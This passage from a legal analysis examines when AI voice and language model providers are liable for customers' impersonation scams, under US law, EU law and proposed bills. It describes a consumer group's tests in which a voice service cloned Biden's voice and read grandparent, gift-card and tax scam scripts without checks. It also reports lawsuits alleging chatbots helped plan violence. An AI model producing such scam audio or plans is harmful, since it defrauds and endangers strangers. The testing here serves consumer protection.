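For a few months in 2024, the FTC seemed likely to write a rule aimed directly at AI companies. In 2022 it had proposed to ban impersonating businesses and government agencies, and supplying the means to do so. The text of the supplier ban did not mention whether a supplier had to know about the impersonation. More than 20 commenters addressed the point. Some wanted the ban as it stood, because the scammers were often abroad while their suppliers were in the United States. Most supported the idea but wanted changes, and several feared strict liability (liability without fault) for companies that did not know what a customer was doing. An industry group that fights email and phone abuse instead suggested a safe harbour to protect companies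 that acted promptly and verified customers well.

The FTC left the supplier ban out of its final *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), but immediately proposed a narrower version covering suppliers who knew or had reason to know of the impersonation. It gave "an AI platform that creates images, video, or text" as an example of who might be covered.

In December 2024 the FTC decided not to go ahead with the narrower version of the supplier ban "at this time". A hearing took place on 17 January 2025, according to *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, but by then only the question of impersonating individuals was left. The FTC still lists the Impersonation Rule among its current rulemakings for 2026, but there is no sign that it plans to revive the ban.

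The loss matters mainly because it limits the money the FTC can recover. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided in AMG Capital Management v. FTC that the agency could no longer obtain refunds for consumers through its usual route to court. When someone breaks a specific rule, the FTC can still seek both refunds and civil penalties. Under Section 5 alone, it has to win an administrative case and then file a second case in federal court before it can seek refunds. An operator who impersonates a bank therefore faces penalties under the rule, while a provider that knowingly supplies the voice he uses probably faces, at first, an order to stop.

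### Assisting telemarketers

The FTC's one rule about helpers is in its 1995 Telemarketing Sales Rule, which bans giving "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that they are breaking the rule's provisions on deceptive and abusive calls. The agency first proposed a "knew or should have known" standard but raised it after businesses objected. Conscious avoidance is close to wilful blindness in criminal law, so carelessness is not enough for liability.

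The FTC (2026) told the Senate that it had brought 175 actions over unwanted or deceptive calls, against 575 companies and 449 individuals, and had collected nearly $400 million from them. Most of the defendants were callers and sellers, but some were companies that carried the calls. Globex Telecom was the first internet-telephone company the FTC pursued for carrying such calls. In 2020, it and its associates agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle.

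XCast Labs, another internet-telephone company, more closely resembles the warned provider. The Justice Department sued it on the FTC's behalf in 2023, alleging that it had carried billions of illegal robocalls, including some from callers who claimed to represent the Social Security Administration. The government said XCast kept serving the customers behind the calls after repeated warnings, including a letter from the FTC in January 2020. XCast settled in January 2024. It agreed to screen its customers and accepted a $10 million penalty, which it did not have to pay because it could not afford it.

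Supplying the voice may count as "substantial assistance" if, as the FTC explained in 1995, the help is more than casual or incidental dealing. The government has treated internet-telephone service, a standard product that many companies sell, as enough, though in settlements, not contested judgments. Payment processing has also counted. In FTC v. WV Universal Management (2017), an appeals court upheld a judgment against a card processor that had opened accounts for a telemarketing scam despite warning signs in the applications. The processor was liable jointly with the scammers for the full $1.7 million that consumers lost, not just for its fees.

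Supplying a synthetic voice seems at least as substantial a form of help as carrying the calls or processing the payments, because the model providers generate the deceptive speech. The usual objection, that the operator could have bought the same thing elsewhere, was just as true of XCast.

The harder question is whether the calls are telemarketing, which the rule defines as a campaign to induce people to buy goods or services or give to charity. A caller who sells a worthless fraud-protection plan in a bank's name clearly meets that definition, but one who only tricks people into giving up their passwords, as CallFlow is designed to do, is not selling anything. The FTC could argue that the caller is pretending to offer a security service, but a court might well find that argument strained. The rule therefore applies more clearly to a provider whose customer makes fraudulent sales calls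 than to one whose customer steals passwords to empty bank accounts.

### The fake Biden call and the FCC

Telephone companies answer mainly to a different agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In February 2024 it ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers generally need a person's consent before using one. Recipients of an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful, even if they lost no money. For the 10,000 calls in the example case, that comes to at least $5 million a month.

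But the Act applies to whoever makes the call. In 2015 the FCC said that a calling platform might count as the caller if it was closely enough involved, and that one factor was whether it knowingly let clients use the platform illegally. A speech provider that neither dials the numbers nor chooses them is less directly involved than a calling platform. The Supreme Court also held in McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson (2025) that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act, so a judge could reject either ruling.

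The ruling came less than three weeks after the best-known AI robocall. Just before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call. The FCC fined him $6 million for sending the calls with a false caller number, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

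Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the network, paid $1 million in August 2024. Phone companies attach a digital rating to each call to show how sure they are that the caller may use the number displayed. Lingo had given these calls the highest rating on its customer's word alone. The FCC did not have to prove that Lingo knew about the fake voice, because phone companies have their own duty to verify that callers may use the numbers displayed.

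Audio analysts traced the voice to ElevenLabs, which reportedly suspended the account that made it. The FCC took no action against ElevenLabs. The FCC could fine the phone company that carried the recording because a specific rule required carriers to make certain checks, but no such rule applied to ElevenLabs.

### The Speechify complaint

In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, working with law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked the FTC and the state attorneys general to act against Speechify, a speech company that began as a reading aid for people with dyslexia. The *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes how the group opened free and paid accounts and tried to misuse them.

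Speechify did not check who its users were, as Consumer Reports had already found. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and of Biden, and neither of the company's consent steps confirmed that the speaker had agreed. They then submitted scripts for familiar scams, including a false delivery fee, a boss who needs gift cards, a tax demand and a grandchild in jail, and the service read them all aloud without a warning. It also reproduced the message from the New Hampshire robocall in the cloned Biden voice, more than two years after the original.

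Much of the group's case rests on Speechify's own statements. The company advertised that customers could "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and promoted a Barack Obama voice simulator for pranks, although its terms prohibit deceptive cloning. Speechify also states in its terms that it does not systematically review what users submit.

The group's main claims are that Speechify's practices are unfair and deceptive. It calls them unfair because Speechify sells voice cloning without identity checks, real proof of consent or any screening of scripts, the people harmed are strangers who cannot protect themselves, and better checks would cost little. It calls the consent process deceptive because the step checks nothing but gives the impression of a safeguard. The complaint also covers free-account limits that do not work and an undisclosed no-refund policy. In appendices, the group argues that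 the company has broken laws on voice cloning and digital forgery in Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Washington state.

Speechify does not seem to have responded publicly, and neither the FTC nor any attorney general seems to have announced an investigation.

The complaint's biggest gap is the one that defeated the Rytr case. It does not name anyone who lost money to a voice made with Speechify, or identify a real scam call that used one. It cites the FTC's total for all imposter scams, most of which may not have involved a cloned voice. The testers showed that the service would produce the material, but the FTC had shown the same about Rytr. The step from output to harm is shorter with voice cloning, because a convincing message from a grandchild in jail has no legitimate use as a first draft. Even so, the present commissioners would want the complaint to identify a victim.

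The group does not make a means-and-instrumentalities claim, perhaps because it could not show that Speechify knew of any particular fraudster. It argues that the company has been on notice since Consumer Reports examined it in 2025. But that examination alerted Speechify only to a weak safeguard, not to a criminal customer, so the company is in the position of the unaware provider.

Deception claims are legally the safest because they concern what Speechify told people, and the FTC still pursues companies that misdescribe their AI products. But the people misled are Speechify's customers, while a grandmother who pays a fake bail bond never saw the consent box. Speechify could also satisfy the law by removing the box and admitting that it checks nothing, which would be more honest but would not make anyone safer.

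Some of the other claims distract from these. The refund-policy claim is unrelated to scams, as the group acknowledges. The state-law arguments vary in quality. Washington's statute requires an intent to defraud or some other unlawful purpose, and the group infers this partly from the software reading out a test script. The document is also still headed "Draft Complaint", which is a minor weakness.

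State officials are probably more likely than the FTC to pursue companies that help deceivers. Every state has its own law against unfair or deceptive practices, and Hogan Lovells' lawyers expected more enforcement to move to the states after the Rytr reversal. Ferguson has told senators that overseas call centres "don't bat an eye" at civil enforcement, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC's AI portfolio is about to get bigger* (2026). That supports pursuing suppliers that US authorities can reach, though he did not draw that conclusion. He said the FTC was open to new powers from Congress.

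### The example case under these rules

| Rule | What the government must show about the provider | Who can enforce it | Money for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness | Its practice causes harm that victims cannot avoid and that outweighs the benefits | FTC; states under their own laws | Hard for the FTC to get; often available under state law |
| Means and instrumentalities | It knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would deceive people | FTC; some states | As above |
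| Telemarketing Sales Rule | It substantially assisted a telemarketer, and knew of the violations or consciously avoided knowing | FTC, states, and victims who each lost more than $50,000 | Refunds, and penalties of up to $53,088 per violation |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | It was so involved that it made the call | FCC, states, people who were called | $500 to $1,500 per call in private suits |

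The participating provider would be liable under nearly all of these rules. It knows what the calls are for, and a voice it has tuned for a fraudster is close to an inherently deceptive product. If it also wrote sales material for the platform, it would have done what MindSift did.

The unaware provider is safe under the telemarketing rule. In a parallel case involving money transfers, the FTC sued Walmart in 2022 because scammers were collecting victims' money at its counters. A judge dismissed the telemarketing claim but let the unfairness claim continue, and Walmart settled for $10 million in 2025. Unfairness is therefore the main risk for the unaware provider, and the outcome depends on which practice the government challenges. Selling synthetic speech has enormous benefits, but few of them come from letting customers speak as a bank without asking whether they work for one. If asking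 stopped one operation like the example platform every month, it would be worthwhile even if it cost honest customers up to $120,000 a month. The present FTC would be unlikely to make that argument, but a state attorney general could make it now and point to 30 actual victims, whereas the FTC could point to none in Rytr.

Means and instrumentalities is a weaker claim against the unaware provider because it requires showing "reason to know". The 10,000 calls in a bank's name would show only carelessness in an accomplice case. They might count for more here, but the provider could answer that many call centres work for banks.

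These rules depart furthest from accomplice law when a provider keeps serving a named account after receiving a credible report about it. The provider then knows, or at least has reason to know, what the account is doing, and the FTC need not show that it wanted the calls to work. It is much like the clockmaker in Waltham Watch, which also continued an ordinary commercial arrangement after learning what its partner was doing. As the FTC described the law in December 2025, this provider has broken Section 5. Its best defences are that Congress never authorised what amounts to aiding-and-abetting liability, and that it needed time to check the report.

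If the calls count as telemarketing, the provider's theoretical maximum penalty for 10,000 of them is about $531 million. A court would not impose that for an account worth $3,000 a month, but the figure would influence settlement talks, and the FTC could also seek the $120,000 the victims lost. If the calls do not count, the likely result is an order to stop serving customers the provider knows are fraudsters, with penalties only if it does so again. The 30 victims lost $4,000 each, too little to sue under the telemarketing rule themselves. They would need to use a state consumer law, and some of those protect only people who bought something from the defendant.

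## Negligence and product liability for a customer's fraud

A victim who cannot rely on a consumer statute can still sue under tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on when one person must compensate another for harm. She can claim negligence, arguing that the provider was careless, or product liability, arguing that it sold something with a dangerous flaw. Neither claim requires her to prove that the provider knew about the fraud. She would still probably lose in most American states, mainly because she lost money but suffered no injury. A judge could dismiss the case for that reason alone.

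### A duty to strangers

In American law, there is generally no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The main exception is for a defendant with a special relationship to the criminal or the victim. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), a patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that the therapist had to take reasonable care to protect her. In Brown v. USA Taekwondo (2021), the same court confirmed that a defendant who did not create the danger owes no such duty without a special relationship. An AI company has a contract with the platform operator, but selling him synthetic speech doesn't give it a therapist's knowledge of him or much control over what else he does.

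The victim would do better to argue that the provider helped create the danger. In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. A teenager racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver, and the California Supreme Court held the station liable. Georgia's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in Maynard v. Snapchat (2022), in which a driver had crashed, allegedly while speeding to record her speed with one of the app's filters. The court held that a manufacturer's duty to design against foreseeable risks can protect people hurt by a user's wrongful conduct, though it left open whether the filter had caused the crash. On that reasoning, a company that lets anyone impersonate any bank has built a foreseeable risk into its service.

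Courts are more reluctant to impose liability when the user intends harm. In Hamilton v. Beretta (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty of careful marketing to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The court reasoned that the makers were too far removed from the shootings and that the number of possible claimants was very large.

Banks are a closer comparison, because they also open accounts for strangers who turn out to be thieves. In Eisenberg v. Wachovia Bank (2002), a federal appeals court held that a bank owed no duty to a man who was not its customer and had wired money to a swindler's account there. In Huggins v. Citibank (2003), a man tried to sue banks that had issued credit cards to someone using his name. He proposed a claim of "negligent enablement of imposter fraud", which would also fit a scam victim's case, but South Carolina's Supreme Court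 refused to recognize it.

Alabama's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in Patrick v. Union State Bank (1996). A bank opened an account for an impostor who used Ms Patrick's identity papers. The impostor wrote bad cheques, and the police jailed Ms Patrick. The court held that the bank owed her a duty to check who was opening the account. A model provider's sign-up check serves much the same purpose. Unlike the bank, which had Ms Patrick's name, a speech provider does not know whom its customer will phone.

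The argument for a duty is much stronger when the provider has been warned about a customer. The provider then knows which account is dangerous and which bank's customers are at risk, and it can itself cut off the account's access to the model. Some courts would probably find that enough to impose a duty, though none seems to have decided this for a model provider. OpenAI's argument in the Florida State University case that it had no duty to warn may lead to an early ruling on a related question. But nobody had reported the gunman to OpenAI, so a ruling for the company would not settle whether a warned provider has a duty.

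### A product or a service

Under strict liability, a seller of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if the seller was careful. The rule does not cover services. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a later edition of the summary that many state courts follow, defines a product as something tangible but lets courts include other things that people sell and use in a similar way, such as electricity.

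A hosted model has features of both a product and a service. The customer never receives a copy and usually pays by use, as with a service. But like a product maker, the company supplies the same thing to thousands of customers and does no work for any particular one.

The leading decision is Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a suit over a 14-year-old's suicide. The company argued that its chatbot app was software, not a product. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the product claims. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that she treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression in it. A missing check on users' ages counted as a defect in the app. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as extending the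 reasoning in federal social media cases, where courts look at what a feature does instead of asking whether the whole platform is a product.

That distinction would help a scam victim if she framed her claim carefully. A complaint that the model spoke a false sentence would be about content, so she could instead complain that the provider let a customer speak as a bank without verifying its identity. That failure is close to the missing age check in Garcia.

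But Garcia was one trial judge's early decision, and the parties settled before an appeal court could review it. California's state courts have been less willing to treat software as a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the jury did not consider the product claims because the court had decided that social media platforms are not products.

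California courts will also test whether ChatGPT is a product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) published the order that brought 12 suits against OpenAI together in San Francisco. The group's official name is only a label, not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, much less a defective one.

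The California verdict also suggests that the "product" label matters less than the amount of debate about it implies. Plaintiffs who lose their product liability claims can still win a negligence claim over careless design, which in many states requires nearly the same proof as a design-defect claim.

### Safeguards as the missing design

A product has a design defect if the whole line is unreasonably dangerous, even when each unit is exactly as the maker intended. Most courts use a risk-utility test, which weighs the danger of the design against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. Under the Restatement (Third), the plaintiff normally has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. California has been easier on plaintiffs since Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978). Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the maker has to prove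 that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Some states also let a plaintiff argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, make that argument about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The argument fits a scam victim's case poorly, because the consumer of the synthetic voice is the fraudster, and the voice worked as he expected.

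A scam victim would therefore have to offer a safeguard as the alternative design, as plaintiffs in the chatbot suits do. In the complaint over the death of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old ChatGPT user, his parents propose refusing to continue conversations about self-harm and referring users to real crisis help, and they point to guardrails that others already use, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). A scam victim could likewise cite Descript's spoken-consent step to show that a voice company can require more than a ticked box.

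However, the safeguard has to be one that would have stopped this particular fraud. A consent check would not have stopped a call in the voice of an invented bank employee, so the best candidate is requiring customers who speak as a bank to prove that they work for it. If 2,000 of the speech provider's business customers speak in a bank's name, checking them at $50 each would cost $100,000. If the check kept the operator in the example case out of business for a month, it would save victims $120,000, which is more than it cost. If he found another voice within a week, it would save them about $28,000, and the provider would have to stop four such platforms to justify the expense.

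A jury needs some evidence of how often a safeguard works, though not numbers this exact. Providers do not publish that evidence, so the victim's lawyer would have to get it from the company during the lawsuit. That makes these cases expensive, and an expert witness on AI safeguards could easily charge more than the $4,000 that each victim lost.

The provider would reply that the realism that makes a voice dangerous also makes it useful. Courts seldom hold that a product is defective just because criminals can misuse it. A knife maker, for example, does not have to sell blunt knives. This is a good answer to a complaint that the voice sounds too human, but a weaker one to a complaint about inadequate account checks, since a real bank's call centre could pass the checks and get the same voice.

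A warning would help little. The customer does not need one, and the provider has no direct way to reach the people he will phone. The provider could make the voice announce that it is artificial, but the Heiding experiment suggests that this would help only a little.

When a provider ignores a report about one account, a victim of that account's fraud should plead ordinary negligence in how the company ran its service. Ignoring the report is not a design defect, because the design is the same for every customer.

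### The maker of a part

A speech model is only one part of a fraud platform, and American law protects companies that make parts. Under the Restatement (Third), a component supplier is liable in two situations:

- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The supplier takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration makes that product defective, and the defect causes the harm.

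The rule exists because the supplier of a general-purpose part cannot study every product someone might build with it. DuPont sold Teflon to a company that used it in jaw implants, which broke down in patients' bodies. In 1996, a federal appeals court held that DuPont was not liable because the Teflon itself was not defective and DuPont had not designed the implant. A model provider can make the same argument about a fraud platform, and can add that the platform worked as its maker intended.

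The victim's strongest reply is that a hosted model, unlike a roll of Teflon, includes the provider's account checks and monitoring. If those are unreasonably weak, she can argue that the component itself is defective, but she would again have to prove a better design.

Garcia shows how a model supplier might be liable for helping to integrate its model into a customer's product. Judge Conway let the product claims proceed against Google and the app's two founders as well as Character.AI, Futurism reported. The plaintiff had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app, and the judge accepted that this could make Google liable as a component maker. A model provider gives no such help to a fraud operator who signs up online with a stolen card, so it would not be liable on this ground.

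The participating provider is clearly at risk of liability because it tuned a voice for the platform. Providers that know nothing about the fraud are also at risk. AI companies lend engineers to large customers to help set up their phone agents. If one of those customers is a front for fraudsters, the provider has taken a substantial part in the integration, and the rule does not require that it knew what the integration was for. Asking a few questions about the customer's business before the engineers start would be an easy precaution.

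Some campaigners want to remove most of this protection. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that works on risks from advanced AI, proposes a model bill that would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters it". Connecting a model to a telephone line does not alter it much, and scam calls are foreseeable. But frontier models are among the most capable available at the time, so the bill might not cover a cheap voice or a small language model like the one in CallFlow.

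### The criminal in between

The victim also has to show that the provider's carelessness caused her loss. The provider will argue that the operator would have bought a voice elsewhere, and the strength of that argument depends on how he finds his victims. If he works through a fixed list of stolen phone numbers, closing his account for three days only delays the calls by three days. If he dials new numbers every day, someone he reached on Tuesday would probably never have heard from him if he had been unable to make calls that day, so she can argue that the open account caused her loss.

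The provider's other argument is that a deliberate crime was a superseding cause, an event that breaks the link between its conduct and the loss. In Ashley County v. Pfizer (2009), Arkansas counties sued drug companies over cold remedies that criminals had turned into methamphetamine, seeking to recover the costs of dealing with the drug. A federal appeals court ruled for the companies because it found that the real cause of those costs was the crimes of the people who made and sold methamphetamine. The companies knew about the misuse, but they had sold an ordinary medicine to shops.

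A crime does not break the causal link if the defendant should have guarded against that crime. In Kush v. City of Buffalo (1983), a school failed to lock up dangerous chemicals. Two student employees stole some and left them in bushes, where an eight-year-old found them and burned himself. New York's highest court held the school board liable because preventing theft by young people was the reason for locking up the chemicals. A fraud victim would argue that preventing fraud is likewise the reason for checking customers who want an AI model to speak as a bank.

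Timing also helps the victim's case when the model is hosted. The drug companies had sold the cold medicine long before anyone cooked it. In a CallFlow-style call, the operator sets up the system first, and the provider's model then generates every deceptive sentence while the victim is on the line, so it is hard to argue that the provider's part ended before the crime. A developer of an open-weight model is much more like the drug companies, because it published the files and had nothing more to do with them.

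### Losing money without an injury

Even if the victim wins on all of these points, she must still overcome the rule against recovering pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. American courts generally do not let people recover such losses in negligence from someone they had no dealings with. The rule is stricter in product liability, where the Restatement (Third) allows compensation for lost money only when it follows from harm to the claimant, to certain people close to her, or to her property other than the defective product itself. The $4,000 in the example case does not qualify, because a bank balance is money the bank owes the customer, and courts do not normally treat its loss as property damage.

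Judges adopted the rule mainly because they feared liability would have no limit. After the 2015 gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost trade. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover that lost income in negligence. If the shops could sue, so could their suppliers, and the court saw no sensible place to draw the line.

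That reason applies poorly to fraud. In the example case, the operator targeted each of the 30 victims directly, and their losses equal the $120,000 he took. But courts apply the rule by category, and few would make an exception for scam victims without a precedent.

Some states have left room for such a duty. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail (1985) that a defendant can owe a duty to an identifiable group that it knows, or has reason to know, is likely to lose money. The airline had to evacuate its terminal after a chemical leak in a nearby rail yard. Under that test, a provider that has been warned and knows which bank the calls impersonate could owe a duty to the bank's customers.

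Pennsylvania has an even better precedent in Dittman v. UPMC (2018). Thieves stole the personal data of about 62,000 employees from a hospital group and used it to file false tax returns. The state's Supreme Court let the employees sue the group for negligence, even though their losses were financial and criminals had directly caused them. The employer had required them to hand over the data and then created the risk by storing it carelessly. A model provider could fairly respond that, unlike the employer, it never dealt with the victims.

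Several other claims avoid the rule:

- **Aiding and abetting fraud.** Fraud is a wrong about money, so courts do not apply the bar to someone who knowingly helps with it. The participating provider gets no protection, and in some states neither does the warned provider.
- **State consumer statutes.** Many allow claims for lost money, subject to their own limits on who can sue.
- **Breach of a statutory duty.** Plaintiffs in four of the eight ChatGPT cases described in the motion to coordinate them rely on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness. A fraud victim would need a statute that required the provider to screen its customers, and one that protects people from financial loss.
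- **Personal injury.** A victim who has a heart attack during the call, or kills himself after losing his savings, has suffered the kind of harm that tort law covers.

Under the last of these, oddly, a provider might owe a great deal to one person who lost $4,000 and collapsed, but nothing to 30 others who each lost the same amount.

The chatbot suits do not have this problem. Five of those eight ChatGPT cases are wrongful-death claims over users aged 16 to 48. Others involve people whom a user harmed. In the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, a judge let a federal suit proceed in April 2026 despite a parallel case in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. In another suit, plaintiffs allege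 that ChatGPT drew up a "personalized plan" to help a North Carolina woman murder her husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

| Element | Chatbot-injury suits | Scam victim in the example case |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Usually easier, since the injured person was often the provider's own user | Difficult, because the victim is a stranger whom a customer phoned |
| Product | Unsettled, with Garcia in the plaintiffs' favour | Unsettled, and the provider sold only a component |
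| Defect | Missing protection for vulnerable users | Missing checks on who the customer is |
| Intervening crime | None in the suicide cases; central in the shooting and murder cases | Always present, and committed by the customer |
| Damage | Death or injury | Money only |

Wins for the families would help fraud victims argue that a hosted model is a product and that a missing safeguard can be a defect. The murder cases could also produce useful rulings on duty and intervening crime. But no result in any of these cases would remove the bar on recovering pure economic loss. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight state attorneys general filed further suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of their claims resemble those that states had brought against Meta, so these suits are also unlikely to help much.

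### Europe's new directive

The EU has settled several issues that American judges are still arguing about. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, and its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) specifically include AI systems. A hosted speech model is therefore a product. It may also be a component, and the manufacturer of a defective component is liable under the directive if the maker of the finished product integrated the component and it made that product defective.

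The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the provider's liability. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which would protect a hobbyist's open-weight model but not necessarily a company's.

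But only three kinds of damage count:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property that people use only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes

A scam victim's savings do not seem to fit any of them, and under the recitals pure economic loss does not by itself lead to liability. The victim's changed bank balance is hard to call corrupted data, because it correctly records that the money has gone. If a malicious app like the one in Balonx wiped the victim's family photographs, the cost of restoring them would count, but the victim would have to blame the app, since the speech model did nothing to the phone.

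A victim who develops a depressive illness after the fraud could claim for the illness, the cost of treatment and lost earnings. She would probably still not recover the $4,000, because the directive covers only financial losses that result from the injury, and she lost the money before she fell ill.

The recitals also exclude information, such as the content of media files, from the definition of a product. A victim therefore could not claim that the audio clip was defective and would have to argue that the defect was in the model or its safeguards. Models already on the market, such as GPT-4o-mini, will probably stay under the 1985 directive unless the provider changes them enough that they count as new products. That directive does not compensate pure economic loss either.

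The new directive leaves national law on fault in place, but German and English law both limit negligence claims for purely financial loss. The German Civil Code protects life, health, freedom, property and similar rights against carelessness, but not money in general. A German victim would have to show that the provider assisted the fraud, or deliberately caused harm in a way that offends good morals. English courts rarely find a duty to avoid pure economic loss unless the defendant has taken on responsibility towards the claimant, which a speech company has not done for a stranger its customer phones. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but abandoned it in 2025.

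### What the AI LEAD Act would change

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill before the US Senate, would count lost money as harm, which the EU chose not to do. Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. Their main concern was children and chatbots, and Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car in his office's announcement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). But the bill's definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so it would also cover fraud.

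The bill would classify every AI system as a product, which would settle the argument over whether AI is a service instead. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and a deployer as anyone who uses or operates one. Both definitions cover people acting for themselves or for others. In the example case, both model providers are developers. The platform operator is a deployer of their models and also the developer of the fraud platform, because he built his own AI system from those models. The affiliates who use the platform are also deployers.

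A claimant could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. She could also sue over a system that was "unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", and the developer would be liable on that ground even if it had taken all possible care. Victims would not need a contract with the developer to sue.

For a negligent design claim, the bill requires the victim to offer a reasonable alternative design unless the existing one is "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define this phrase. The bill states the requirement for negligent design but not for strict liability, so a victim's lawyer would plead strict liability and argue that the victim need not offer an alternative. A court might well reject that reading, since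 it would make the harsher form of liability easier to prove.

The victim would still have to show that the defect was a proximate (close enough) cause of her loss, so the provider could make the intervening-crime argument, though the words about foreseeable misuse would weaken it. The provider could also argue that the operator had made a "substantial modification", because a developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by such a change. But the bill limits that term to changes that the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate, and the provider expects customers to build things like phone agents.

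Under the bill, a deployer who intentionally misuses a system would be liable as if he were its developer. The platform operator clearly fits that description, though victims would still have to find him. A reseller would probably also be a deployer, but a court would have to dismiss it from the case if it had done nothing wrong and the developer was before the court and able to pay.

For fraud victims, the provisions on bringing a case may matter as much as the definitions. The 30 victims could sue as a class in federal court and recover reasonable lawyers' fees, and a state attorney general could also sue on their behalf. These provisions would make it practical to sue over a loss of $4,000. The victims would have four years from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), would apply to any suit filed after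 it takes effect, even over earlier harm. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections.

A provider unaware of the fraud would face the biggest change, because the economic-loss rule now protects it almost completely. Under the bill, its defence would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. A provider that had been warned would also be at greater risk, although the bill mainly covers how a developer designs its system and has little on how it handles reports. A victim could argue that the provider supplies a hosted model anew with each request, and so kept supplying a defective product after the warning.

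The bill has little chance of becoming law this year. As of 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it only as introduced. Peter Welch and Angus King joined as sponsors in March, according to PRIA, a site that tracks legislation. Unless it passes, the bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Durbin cannot reintroduce it because he is retiring from the Senate.

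Its ideas have spread to other proposals. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would also make developers liable for financial harm, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). In October, Representative Lori Trahan published a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

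Other proposals would do little for scam victims, or would leave them worse off. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the "duty of care" senators were discussing in September would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The duty is aimed at catastrophes, and a scam that emptied 30 bank accounts would not qualify. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws, which could remove protections that states have added. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, which Steptoe also lists as introduced, would give some AI developers immunity from civil suits if they meet certain conditions.

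## Whether intermediary protections cover what a model produces

A model provider sued over a scam call can argue that someone else supplied the words. In the United States, this defense relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from most liability for information their users supply. The defense probably fails for a language model that composes a scammer's replies, but it may well succeed for a speech model that reads out a script. Platforms such as CallFlow use both kinds of model. The EU also protects intermediaries, but hosts lose that protection if they learn of illegal content and leave it up, and it is doubtful whether a generative model counts as an intermediary.

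### The elements of Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 ruling in which a New York court held Prodigy, an early online service, responsible for a libel on its message board because it deleted other posts for bad taste. CompuServe, a competitor that had no chance to review what it carried, had escaped liability in a similar case. Prodigy received more than 60,000 posts a day and could not read them all, so its safest course was to stop moderating. Congress wanted services to be able to remove some material without becoming liable for everything they missed.

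The protection has three elements:

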